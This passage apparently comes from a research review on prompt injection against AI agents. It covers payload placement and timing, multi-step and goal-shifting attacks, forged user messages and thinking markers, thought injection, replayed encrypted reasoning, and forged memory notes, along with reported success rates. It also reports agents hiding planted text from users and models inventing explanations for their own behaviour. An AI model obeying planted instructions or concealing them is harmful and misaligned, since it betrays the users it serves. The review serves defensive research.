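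*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found no such pattern in a larger set of command-line tasks. Models that took more steps when not under attack tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.5 across models. Within a given model, the correlation between run length and attack success was about zero. The two studies measure length differently, since one hard exercise can take more steps than three easy ones. It is too early to conclude that long tasks protect an agent.

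### Payloads that failed

When GPT-4o read a payload in the tool-use tasks and the attack failed, the model had ignored the instruction in 81.3% of cases, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and explicitly refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% of such cases and refused in 33.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that attacks usually fail because the agent ignores the text, and less often because a safety mechanism rejects it.

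An agent that treats a web page purely as data should carry on with its work, and training may have taught it to do this. From the outside, it looks the same as an agent that skimmed past the hostile text and might obey it next time. If either agent says nothing, the user doesn't learn that the page was hostile.

Nguyen and colleagues report even fewer refusals, at most 1% of attacked runs for each of 19 models, but a language model did the counting. When people labelled a sample of 211 runs, they judged that the agent had recognised and declined the payload in 34 of them (16%). The sample included extra runs on which the automatic judges disagreed, and some runs with defences switched on, so 16% is not an estimate of the overall rate. It does suggest that the 1% figure misses many cases in which an agent noticed the attack and still finished the user's task.

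### Eight agents

With the same stock payload, agents differed far more from one another than one file did from the next. Guo and colleagues give these conditional success rates over all the surfaces in each testbed, leaving out the prompt and the tool description:

| Agent | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
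| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |

For the agents at the top of the table, the study can't show whether they obey instructions on some surfaces more than on others, because almost no attacks succeeded on any surface. The pattern varies among the other agents. Like GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini obey instructions in documentation more than those in code or data. In the tool-use tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to instructions in shared documents and calendar entries, unlike GPT-4o.

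A conditional rate leaves out how often the model opens the file in the first place. Gemini opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its coding runs, against 77% to 88% for code and data files. An attack placed in a README would therefore rarely have reached Gemini, however often it followed the instructions in a README it had read.

In the coding and workflow tasks, the table's differences between models may partly reflect software, because the Claude models ran in Anthropic's agent software and all the others in OpenAI's. Nguyen and colleagues found that such software can matter a great deal. They repeated 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded in a simple command-line agent, this time using the commercial tools Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some decline was likely in any case, since they repeated only the successes,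 but this one is large.

### A payload that learns

Using one fixed payload allows a clean comparison between locations, but it is a weak test of how safe each location is. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write payloads against GPT-4o in the tool-use tasks. It started from example attacks and then learned by reinforcement, with a reward when an attack succeeded and a further reward when the user's task still got done. In the first stage, it learned only what to write, and the text was placed according to a fixed ranking of locations. In the second stage, it also chose the location.

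Separate tests measured how much placement and wording each contributed. On attacker goals that were not in the training data, the stock template succeeded 25.6% of the time in a random place and 34.7% at the end of the highest-ranked surface available, where the learned text succeeded 62.7% of the time. On unfamiliar user tasks, placement mattered more than wording. The better place raised success from 38.8% to 77.1%, and the learned text added less than five points.

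Training the attacker to choose where to put the instruction added little over using a fixed ranking of places. The fully trained attacker succeeded on 59.1% of the new goals and 80.3% of the new tasks, slightly less than when only the text was learned and the ranking chose the place. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the places, it did no better overall, and on tool use its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% for the ranking. An attacker who has a record of which places worked before doesn't need a clever model to choose among them. However, these test sets contain only 24 to 30 cases, and changes to the reward moved some results by tens of percentage points.

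The most worrying result came when the researchers used the trained attacker against GPT-5.4 without further training. Its payloads succeeded in 33.3% of the 30 test cases, while three stock templates had failed in all of them, even when placed where the attacker chose. GPT-5.4 still completed the user's tasks as well as it did without an attack. In the example that Guo and colleagues print, the planted text was in a tool result, where GPT-5.4 had followed the stock payload 0.3% of the time. The text imitated the user's prompt by forging the start of a new user message and repeating the user's real requests around the attacker's goal.

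## Whether hostile text works better early or late in a task

Hostile text seems to work better early in a task, mostly because the agent is more likely to read it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, moved a payload from the first tool result in a short task to the fifth, and its success rate fell from 60% to zero. In about three-quarters of the runs with a later payload, the agent stopped before reaching it.

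### Twenty tasks and five positions

Rashidi's agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model that does not write out long reasoning before it acts. It had 20 office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, each with a planned sequence of three tools and a limit of five turns. In each attacked run, one tool's output included an urgent instruction to do something harmful, such as sending the data to an outside address. The attack succeeded if the agent then used that address, or whatever other target the attacker had named, in a call to a tool that takes action. Each row covers 20 runs, one per task:

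| Position of the poisoned tool result | Runs that read the payload | Runs that obeyed it | Success over all runs | Success among runs that read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The attack's success rate fell from 60% to 20% almost entirely because agents read the payload less often. If they had obeyed it as readily in the second tool result as in the first, the attack would have succeeded in about 23% of runs (0.35 × 0.67), close to the actual rate. In one task, the user asked what meetings they had that week. The agent checked the calendar and answered without calling the contact lookup, which was second in the plan, so a payload there had no effect.

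The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are weaker evidence than they look because no task needed more than three tools. The agent could reach those positions only by making extra calls, which it did in 5 of 40 runs. It is unknown how the agent would treat hostile text at the fourth step of a task that requires four steps.

Agents that read the payload may also obey it less often when it arrives later. They obeyed it in 12 of 18 runs at the first position and in 6 of 19 runs across the four later positions combined. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, but they reuse the same 20 tasks. Rashidi suggests that a few ordinary tool results give the agent a firmer sense of its task, which makes an unrelated instruction easier to ignore. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Rashidi attributes the decline after the second position to agents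 stopping early and not to any change in resistance.

The counts are too unreliable to settle whether hostile text works better early or late. One of the two successes at the third position came from a run in which the agent called the third tool first or second (the paper gives both), so that attack was not really a late one. The counts could also understate how well late attacks work, because a software fault kept the payload from the agent in five combinations of task and position, at least four of them at the third position. Rashidi judged whether an agent had read the payload by counting its tool calls, so some runs recorded as resistance may never have contained the payload.

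The set of tasks also differs by position, because only some tasks require the agent to continue after the first tool result. For example, to summarise a report, the agent must find the file and then open it. In the four file tasks, the payload succeeded three times in the second tool result and twice in the first. Rashidi recommends that developers with limited resources check at least the first tool result, where 12 of the 18 successes occurred, and also the second for file tasks. An attacker who knew that a developer checked only the first result would put the payload in the second.

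The payload's wording mattered about as much as its position. Placed in the first tool result, a plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded in 15.

Changing the turn limit made almost no difference. At the first position, the success rate was 60% with a limit of three or five turns and 65% with seven. A chart in the paper shows 10% for a limit of three, but the detailed results list 12 successes in 20 runs, so the chart is probably wrong.

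Claude Haiku 4.5 did not obey the payload at any position. With the payload in the first tool result, it made no tool calls in 9 of 20 runs, sometimes answering as though it had already read the calendar. In the other 11, it called a tool and did not act on the instruction. Part of its perfect score therefore comes from runs in which it didn't do the task. Because the attack never succeeded, these results can't show whether timing matters.

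### Longer tasks

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested timing on tasks that averaged about 16 steps. The researchers first ran the tasks without an attack to identify the places the agent read. They then planted the payload in the earliest of these, the second earliest or a random one, always using the same type of attack. Earlier payloads consistently succeeded more often.

This is better evidence that early text has an advantage beyond being more likely to be read, because the agent would normally reach all of these places. Agents vary from run to run, though, so some later payloads may still have gone unread. The places also differ in more than timing, since the first thing an agent reads might be a search result and a later one a customer's comment. And an agent that reads a payload early has more steps left to carry it out, even if it trusts the text no more than it would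 later.

Earlier models gave mixed results. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, and placed the hostile message either in the first screenshot (for example, as the first email in an inbox) or in a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late messages and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones. Guo and colleagues found no trend with GPT-5.4 in their reading-order test. If early text has an advantage once the agent has read it, that advantage doesn't hold for every model.

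### Failures on the way to the payload

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present StakeBench, a set of attacks on agents that shop in a simulated online store, in *Who Pays the Price?*. They tested two web agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in 3,168 attacked runs. Direct injections succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, depending on the agent and model, while indirect injections, planted in places such as product reviews, succeeded in 42% to 69%. The gap fits the earlier comparisons between the user's prompt and files, but it doesn't measure the effect of placement alone because the nine direct and thirteen indirect attacks used different text.

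To study timing, the researchers varied where BrowserUse started in attacks that push it into buying the wrong product. When it started at the store's homepage, it had to search, choose a product and find the review containing the payload, and the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs. When it started at the payload, the attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs.

After inspecting the runs, Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to fewer failures on the way to the payload, not to greater obedience. If agents that read the payload obeyed it 97.2% of the time in both conditions, about 73% of the runs that started from the homepage must have reached it. But starting at the payload also makes it the first thing the agent reads, so the test changes both whether the agent reads it and when.

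Disrupted shopping tasks can't account for all the failed attacks either. In a related test of the same kind of attack, BrowserUse was again compromised in 70.8% of runs, but only 12.5% of runs disrupted the user's task. So in at least one run in six, the attack failed and the agent still completed the user's task. Some of those agents may have skipped the review, and others may have read it and ignored it.

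Wang and colleagues expect more capable agents to be more exposed because they will reach the hostile review more often. Less reliable agents can get lost on the search page and never read it. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as a lower bound on the threat to better agents.

That holds only if the better agent is just as likely to obey the review once it has read it. In the BrowserUse example, perfect navigation could raise the attack's success rate by a factor of at most about 1.4. Agents can differ far more than that in how well they resist hostile text, as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did in the tests by Guo and colleagues. A newer agent's resistance may therefore outweigh the accidental protection it loses by navigating better.

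### How close the planted goal is to the user's

StakeBench also varied how much the attacker's goal resembled the user's. The user always wanted to buy a particular kind of product, and these are the attack success rates, in percent:

| What the payload asked for | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy another product of the same kind | 70.8 | 79.2 |
| Buy a product of a different kind | 30.6 | 27.8 |
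| Do something other than buy | 5.6 | 27.8 |

An attack that failed could still disrupt the user's task. When the payload was an instruction to do something other than make a purchase, it disrupted the task in 49% of NanoBrowser's runs, more often than it achieved the attacker's goal.

Cao and colleagues found a similar effect by changing the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of runs when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.7% when the user asked for a summary of them. Replying to emails already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more fits the task.

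How much freedom the user's request gives the agent also matters. In one StakeBench attack, the full request let the agent pay with the account's saved details and mentioned time pressure, and the attack succeeded in 77.8% of runs. The rate was 66.0% without permission to pay and 61.1% without the time pressure. The user's request in ShadowLeak was similarly broad.

When hostile text works better at one point in a task, the reason may be that it resembles what the agent is doing then, rather than how early or late it arrives. A shopping agent searches first and pays last, so an instruction to open another page may fit better near the start, and an instruction to buy something near the end. Rashidi acknowledges that the 20 office tasks don't control for this similarity. An instruction to forward a financial report succeeded against an agent that was summarising the report, but an instruction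 to copy an outsider into a thank-you note failed at every position.

### After the agent reads the payload

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, tracked payloads after the agent had read them. (This is not the Wang who was lead author of StakeBench.) Each payload contained a unique code, and software searched for that code in every tool result and tool call. The study covers 764 runs on five models, including 428 attacked runs with no added defence.

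Every model read the payload, so the differences in success must have come from what each model did after reading it. The attack succeeded in 53% of runs on GPT-4o-mini, 25% on DeepSeek's chat model and 3% on GPT-5-mini. It never succeeded in 164 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One scenario used two agents. The first read a poisoned web page and saved a summary to shared memory, and the second read the summary and acted on it. The code appeared in all 8 summaries by GPT-4o-mini, all 8 by DeepSeek, 3 of 20 by GPT-5-mini, and none of the 40 by the two Claude models. In all 19 runs where the code entered the summary, it also appeared in the second agent's outgoing calls.

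In these runs, writing the summary was the safest step. The Claude models read the hostile text but did not copy it into the notes that a later step would rely on. However, the method would wrongly count a summary as clean if it kept the attacker's instruction but dropped the code.

DeepSeek's average combines opposite results. The model obeyed the payload in all 8 runs where it came straight from a web page or database, and in none of the 24 where it was already in the agent's memory. Wang suggests that the model trusts live tool results more than stored notes, though the experiment can't show why.

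The delay between reading and acting also varied. GPT-4o-mini usually acted on the payload in its next step and always within two. DeepSeek mostly took two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and carried out the attack up to 12 steps after reading the payload. Hostile text read early can therefore cause harm many steps later, and a monitor that checks less closely after a few steps without an attack would miss it.

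An attack may show few signs between the agent reading the payload and acting on it. In one scenario, GPT-4o-mini read the payload, emailed the requested report to the right person and then sent a second email to the attacker. Wang measured how far the wording of each step was from the user's task. By this measure, attacked and normal runs looked nearly the same until the second email, when the harm was already done.

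### Attacks spread over several steps

An attacker who controls several things the agent will read can place hostile text both early and late in the task. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that divide the hostile task among several tool results. In one example, each step gives the agent a reason to take the next: a web page sends the agent to search an inbox, a message there sends it to the attacker's site, and the site presents unauthorised changes to a Slack workspace as the fix for an error.

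The researchers compared these attacks, which used up to five planted texts, with a single stock message from AgentDojo. The figures are success rates in percent, with the largest rise first:

| Model | Rise in percentage points | Single message | Spread over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 36.1 | 50.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 | 11.2 | 81.9 | 93.1 |
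| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rise for GPT-5.1 is the most important, since a test with only the stock message would have made the model look almost immune. But the spread-out attack had advantages besides being spread out. One language model planned it for each task, and another rewrote the planted text in response to the agent's actions, while the single message stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues found that allowing more steps helped more than allowing more rounds of rewriting, but each extra step also gives the attacker another attempt, which may explain part of the gain. The attacker also needs control of several places that the agent will visit, which is much harder than sending a single email.

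A subtler attack gradually shifts the agent's goal without ever stating a hostile task. The user tells a shopping agent to choose cheap products, and text in the product descriptions and search results keeps suggesting other priorities, such as a particular brand. Each suggestion looks harmless by itself. Over up to 15 steps, this changed GPT-5.1's goal in 73.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 5.3%. GPT-5.1 was far more vulnerable to this gradual persuasion than to a spread-out attack with a separate hostile task.

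### Whether the original instructions fade

Gradual attacks would be especially worrying if agents lose track of their instructions during long runs even without an attack. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents in a simulated stock market a goal in the system prompt and watched for goal drift, meaning movement away from that goal over time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. Drift was worse when agents were under pressure to change course and when they had spent longer on an intermediate goal. Agents drifted more by failing to act, such as not selling stocks that no longer suited the goal, than by making bad purchases.

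Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal with only minor fluctuations. For those models, the original instructions remained effective throughout the task, though 30 steps is a modest length.

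The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (without extended reasoning) continued the drift, although the correct goal was still in the system prompt. In a harder version with a 32-step intermediate goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell what the earlier agent had bought.

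A model's own history can have the same effect. The researchers let each agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal.

The agent's earlier actions therefore seem to matter more than how long it has been running. This could make a hijack harder to undo, since the hijacked actions stay in the agent's context as an example to follow. That is an extrapolation, because these tests applied pressure through the user's side of the conversation, not through tool results. A smaller test by Menon and colleagues, in which agents ranked emergency-room patients, also suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting.

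Jiang and colleagues tested repeating the user's prompt at every round as a defense. This cut the gradual attack's success rate from 73.7% to 31.0% on GPT-5.1 and from 79.2% to 51.7% on GPT-4o. Against the spread-out attack with a separate hostile task, it made almost no difference on GPT-5.1 (21.5% to 20.8%), perhaps because an agent can retain the user's request and still carry out an extra task. The improvement against the gradual attack is consistent with the original request losing influence as other text accumulates. However, repetition also places the request close to the agent's next action, where it might carry more weight even in a short run.

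## Planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning

On some models, hostile text in a document works far better when it reads like the model's own reasoning than when it reads like an order. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) asked agents to summarise a business document that contained planted text. MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight reasoning model, carried out the attacker's goal in up to half of the runs when the text imitated its reasoning, but in none when it gave ordinary instructions for the same goal.

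Researchers use the term "thought injection" for planted text that imitates a model's own reasoning. A model may do little to re-examine conclusions it has already written, so it may also not question someone else's sentence that it mistakes for its own.

An outsider can normally plant such text only in something the model reads. Experimenters can also write directly into the model's reasoning, between the markers for its start and end. Their results show how much influence text has there.

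### Text placed directly in the thinking

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested four models of the GPT-4o-mini era on 510 attacks from InjecAgent. An ordinary injection in a tool result succeeded 41.9% of the time on average. When the researchers also wrote the agent's next thought for it, stating an intention to do what the attacker asked, the rate rose to 87.8%. Agents sometimes expressed doubts in a thought and then went ahead anyway.

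Their main attack doesn't need access to the agent's thinking. It uses the "foot in the door" effect from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The planted text puts a harmless request, such as a simple sum, before the harmful one. Adding the harmless request raised the average success rate from 41.9% to 76.4%, and the rate on GPT-4o-mini from 9.3% to 54.1%. These percentages exclude runs with malformed output, which were rarer with the harmless request, so including them would make the increase larger.

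When the harmless request was a sum, the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 93.0% when the researchers also wrote a thought that mentioned the sum but not the harmful action. Once the agent had accepted one request from the tool result, it usually followed the next one too.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found a similar effect in three open reasoning models. They asked 50 questions for which one answer appeared more than 99% of the time, such as Einstein in lists of the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. When they inserted into the model's thinking a reason to leave that answer out, the answer appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the reason. Giving hatred of humans as the reason worked about as well as giving a plausible one, or better.

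When the researchers asked why the answer was missing, the models usually invented another explanation. When the real reason was hatred of humans, they gave it only 1% to 18% of the time, but when the real reason was plausible, the largest Qwen model gave it 71% of the time.

Hao and colleagues also moved the same hint between locations. When the hint was in the user's prompt, the model attributed the omission to the user. When it was in the system prompt, the model referred to it in the third person, as something "the assistant's think section" mentioned. The model presented the omission as its own decision only when the hint was in its thinking. This was a small case study that reported no success rates, but it is consistent with the idea that models treat text in their thinking differently from other text.

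Recognising a bad thought doesn't necessarily help a model recover from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they showed the larger models a question and a line of thought about a different question, the models almost always recognised that the thought was irrelevant. But when the researchers began the models' own thinking with unhelpful thoughts, accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original level. They read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after short irrelevant thoughts, and in 28 the model had continued the irrelevant line of thought.

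Larger models recovered less well from short irrelevant thoughts, and the smallest scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues then made the irrelevant thought a harmful question with a short argument for answering it, and the smallest model in each of three families resisted best. When they put the attack in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models resisted better than the smaller ones. A model's resistance to hostile prompts is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to hostile thoughts. These models are small by current standards, and the researchers couldn't test closed models because they had no access to those models' thinking.

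### Who can write there

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit its thinking, but that person already controls the agent. Companies that offer closed models usually encrypt the reasoning before sending it to the developer's software, which returns it with the next request. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature field that the service uses to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

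In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) tried altering encrypted blocks from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the servers rejected every attempt. But they accepted old, unaltered blocks, even from a different account.

In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) had one Claude model produce genuine reasoning in which it accepted a hostile instruction. They then put that reasoning, as an encrypted block, into the record of a long research task. When they resumed the task as a victim might, Claude Opus 4.7 followed the instruction and uploaded a file to the attacker's server after every change. The encryption hid the instruction from anyone reading the record. The victim would have to continue a stranger's session, though, which is much rarer than opening a stranger's email.

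The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them to the companies. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, several of its newest models now read a reasoning block only if it comes from the same account or a linked one. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the service also returns an error if anything earlier in the conversation has changed, unless the developer chooses to drop the affected reasoning. Anthropic mainly wants to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, but the restrictions should also make it harder to plant a hostile block.

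### Forged messages and forged thoughts

An attacker who can write only in a document has to make the model mistake the source of the text. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) did this by imitating the markers that separate system, user and assistant messages. On six open models, this raised the average attack success rate from 5.2% to 32.1% on AgentDojo and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the trained attacker that succeeded against GPT-5.4 also forged a user message.

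For three of the models, Chang and colleagues added a word of agreement between thinking markers, as though the model had already decided to comply. The attack's success rate rose in five of six comparisons, by at most 12 percentage points, and fell slightly in the other. In this attack, the forged thought added little to the effect of the forged messages.

Ye and colleagues used a much more detailed forged thought. Their agent had to summarise a web page while it had access to a file of secrets. When the page contained only a fake user command to upload the file, at most 2% of attacks succeeded on most models, and 26% succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the command, 56% to 70% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

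The quality of the argument hardly mattered. In a separate test, the researchers put harmful requests and forged reasoning in the user's message. The attack succeeded 63% of the time with a plausible justification and 60% with an absurd one, such as the user wearing a green shirt. But when another model rewrote the reasoning in a different style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. This is strong evidence that style matters, though the test used chat requests rather than an agent reading web pages.

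Ye and colleagues call the underlying problem role confusion. They argue that a model's internal state barely distinguishes between text marked as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. The training examples were the same web passages inside each kind of marker, so the classifier couldn't learn to recognise style. They then ran it on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that attributed everything to the user.

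Forged reasoning succeeded 9% of the time when it had the lowest scores and 90% when it had the highest. Some of this difference reflects the effect of style, because the sample combined the original forgeries with their rewritten versions. A test on ordinary agent injections is more convincing because the hostile command stayed the same and only the text around it changed. In that test, success rose from 2% to 70% as the model's internal state became more like its response to a user's words.

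### A poisoned document

Illendula and colleagues tested thought injection on more recent models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2, in 1,200 runs on an isolated network. The planted text was meant to make the agent either open a connection through which the attacker's machine could send commands and read secrets, or add a backdoor to a software project and upload the changed code. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's whole goal, and they reviewed every transcript by hand.

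To get text in a model's own style, they openly asked the model to do the hostile task and copied its reasoning. They tested each model with its own reasoning, with the other model's, and with ordinary instructions that presented the task as a security exercise. Half of the runs had thinking markers around the planted text. These are the success rates, in percent, with 50 runs behind each figure for a named model:

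| Model and planted text | Connection, with markers | Connection, no markers | Backdoor, with markers | Backdoor, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, its own style | 42 | 8 | 50 | 10 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, GLM's style | 20 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, its own style | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2, MiniMax's style | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Either model, ordinary instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Markers and style worked much better together than separately. Ordinary instructions inside markers failed in all 200 runs. Planted text in MiniMax's own style succeeded in 9 of 100 runs without markers and in 46 of 100 with them.

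This is hard to reconcile with the view that style matters and markers have little effect. The results may differ because the studies used different models. The software around the model could also matter, since it may pass the markers in a document to the model either as ordinary characters or as the special tokens that enclose real thinking.

GLM-5.2 resisted far better, and at worst the attack succeeded in 8 of 50 runs. The experiment didn't vary how long the models thought, so it can't show whether longer thinking would have helped.

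Reasoning copied from the model itself may work better partly because of the plan it contains, not just its style. The model may find its own plan for the task easy to follow whoever seems to have written it, as Illendula and colleagues acknowledge. The other model's reasoning also contained a plan and worked less well, but it differed in both plan and style, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

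The ordinary instructions were also a weak baseline. They openly described a search for hidden secrets, and the agents almost always pointed them out to the user. The instructions failed in all 400 runs, which shows that this open approach doesn't work on these models, but a subtler instruction such as the one in ShadowLeak might have done better.

The attacker in this experiment knew which model the agent used and could collect samples of its reasoning in advance. That is easy with an open-weight model and harder with a closed one. Ye and colleagues succeeded against closed models, but the newest one they tested was GPT-5, and neither study covers the strongest closed models of late 2026.

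### What the user would have seen

The researchers also recorded whether the agent's final reply mentioned the planted text. When the text was in the model's own style and had markers around it, MiniMax-M2.5 didn't mention it in 71% of runs with the connection goal and 68% with the backdoor goal. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 100% and 90%. When the planted text was ordinary instructions, between 0% and 18% of replies didn't mention it, depending on the model, the goal and the markers.

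A reply that leaves out the planted text doesn't show that the attack worked or that the agent was trying to hide it. When the attack's goal was a connection and the markers were present, GLM-5.2 never mentioned planted text written in its own style, yet the attack succeeded in only 16% of those runs. In the other runs, the agent did not complete the attack, but the user got no warning that the document was hostile.

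Illendula and colleagues conclude that thinking markers make agents less likely to disclose an injection. Their results support this for text in MiniMax's style. With the connection goal, GLM-5.2 failed to mention that text in 92% of runs with markers and 22% of runs without them. The results don't show the same effect for text in GLM's style, which MiniMax-M2.5 failed to mention slightly more often when the markers were absent.

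### Removing the markers

A developer could delete thinking markers from everything the agent reads. Illendula and colleagues call this unreliable because attacks can work without the markers. On MiniMax-M2.5, deleting them would have cut the success rate of planted text written in the model's own style from 46% to 9%, a large improvement that still leaves the agent exposed.

Removing the markers may help less on other models. In 6,000 further runs, the researchers gave three models a database of customer records to protect and put short forged thoughts in the user's message. Removing the markers cut the share of runs that leaked data from 13.4% to 3.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share was 10.6% with markers and 11.8% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

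According to the paper, removing markers can also move leaks from the final answer into the model's thinking, where a filter that checks only the answer would miss them. Judging by the published percentages, this happened on Qwen3.8-27B, where leaks found only in the thinking rose from about 18 to 33 per thousand runs. On GLM-5.3-Flash, they fell from about 19 to 11.

An attacker can also disguise the markers so that a filter doesn't recognise them. Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the characters in their forged message markers, and the attack still worked better than plain text on all three models they tested.

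Illendula and colleagues recommend, but haven't tested, a filter that detects text written like the deployed model's reasoning, whether or not it has markers. The filter would have to distinguish hostile text from harmless documents that read like someone thinking aloud, and attackers could keep rewriting their text until it passed.

### Forged notes in memory

Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a similar filter in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* and found that rewriting defeated it. Some agents save notes on their reasoning and read them at later steps. An attacker who can write to this memory, for instance through a compromised plugin, can add a false note that a safety check has already happened. The agent may then skip the check, even though the note contains no instruction.

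The filter looked for suspicious wording and stopped every obvious forgery. Forgeries in plainer language got past it and succeeded at least 99% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and 44% of the time on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, about the same rates as with no filter.

Rahman and Kim then tried a defence that doesn't depend on a note's wording. The agent's code keeps a log of the safety checks it has run, and the attacker can't write to that log. If a note leads the agent to skip a check, the software looks for a matching entry and runs the check if there is none. None of 900 attempts with reworded notes succeeded. The defence protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to the log, so it wouldn't stop a forged thought from leading the agent to upload a file.

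## Whether longer reasoning makes an agent harder to hijack

Longer reasoning makes some attacks on agents less successful and others more successful, even against the same model. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts. Extended thinking cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 7.0% when the model was writing code, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% when it was using a browser. Earlier research had offered clearer evidence of a benefit.

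### More effort on OpenAI's o1 models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models. They varied the reasoning effort they requested and measured how much compute the models used. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

The test closest to an agent's work used factual questions that GPT-4 finds hard to answer without looking them up. The model received a question and a web page that contained the answer, along with instructions the researchers had added to output "COMPROMISED". Adding more of these instructions made the attack stronger, but with enough reasoning the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The same happened when the model received a series of web results with the hostile text in the last one.

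This attack was easy to recognise because the instruction had nothing to do with the question. The attacker didn't revise the instruction after failures, and the model had no tools to misuse.

The researchers tested stronger attacks on a set of maths problems. They told the model to ignore everything between two markers and let the attacker write there. One attacker was another language model that revised its text after each failure, up to 25 times. It still succeeded less often when the model under attack reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning usually helped even when the attacker could directly adjust the numbers that represent words inside the model, though a large enough attack of this kind remained quite effective.

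Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing which of five effort levels they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts, so the benefit didn't rise steadily with effort.

### Vague rules, too little thinking and wasted thinking

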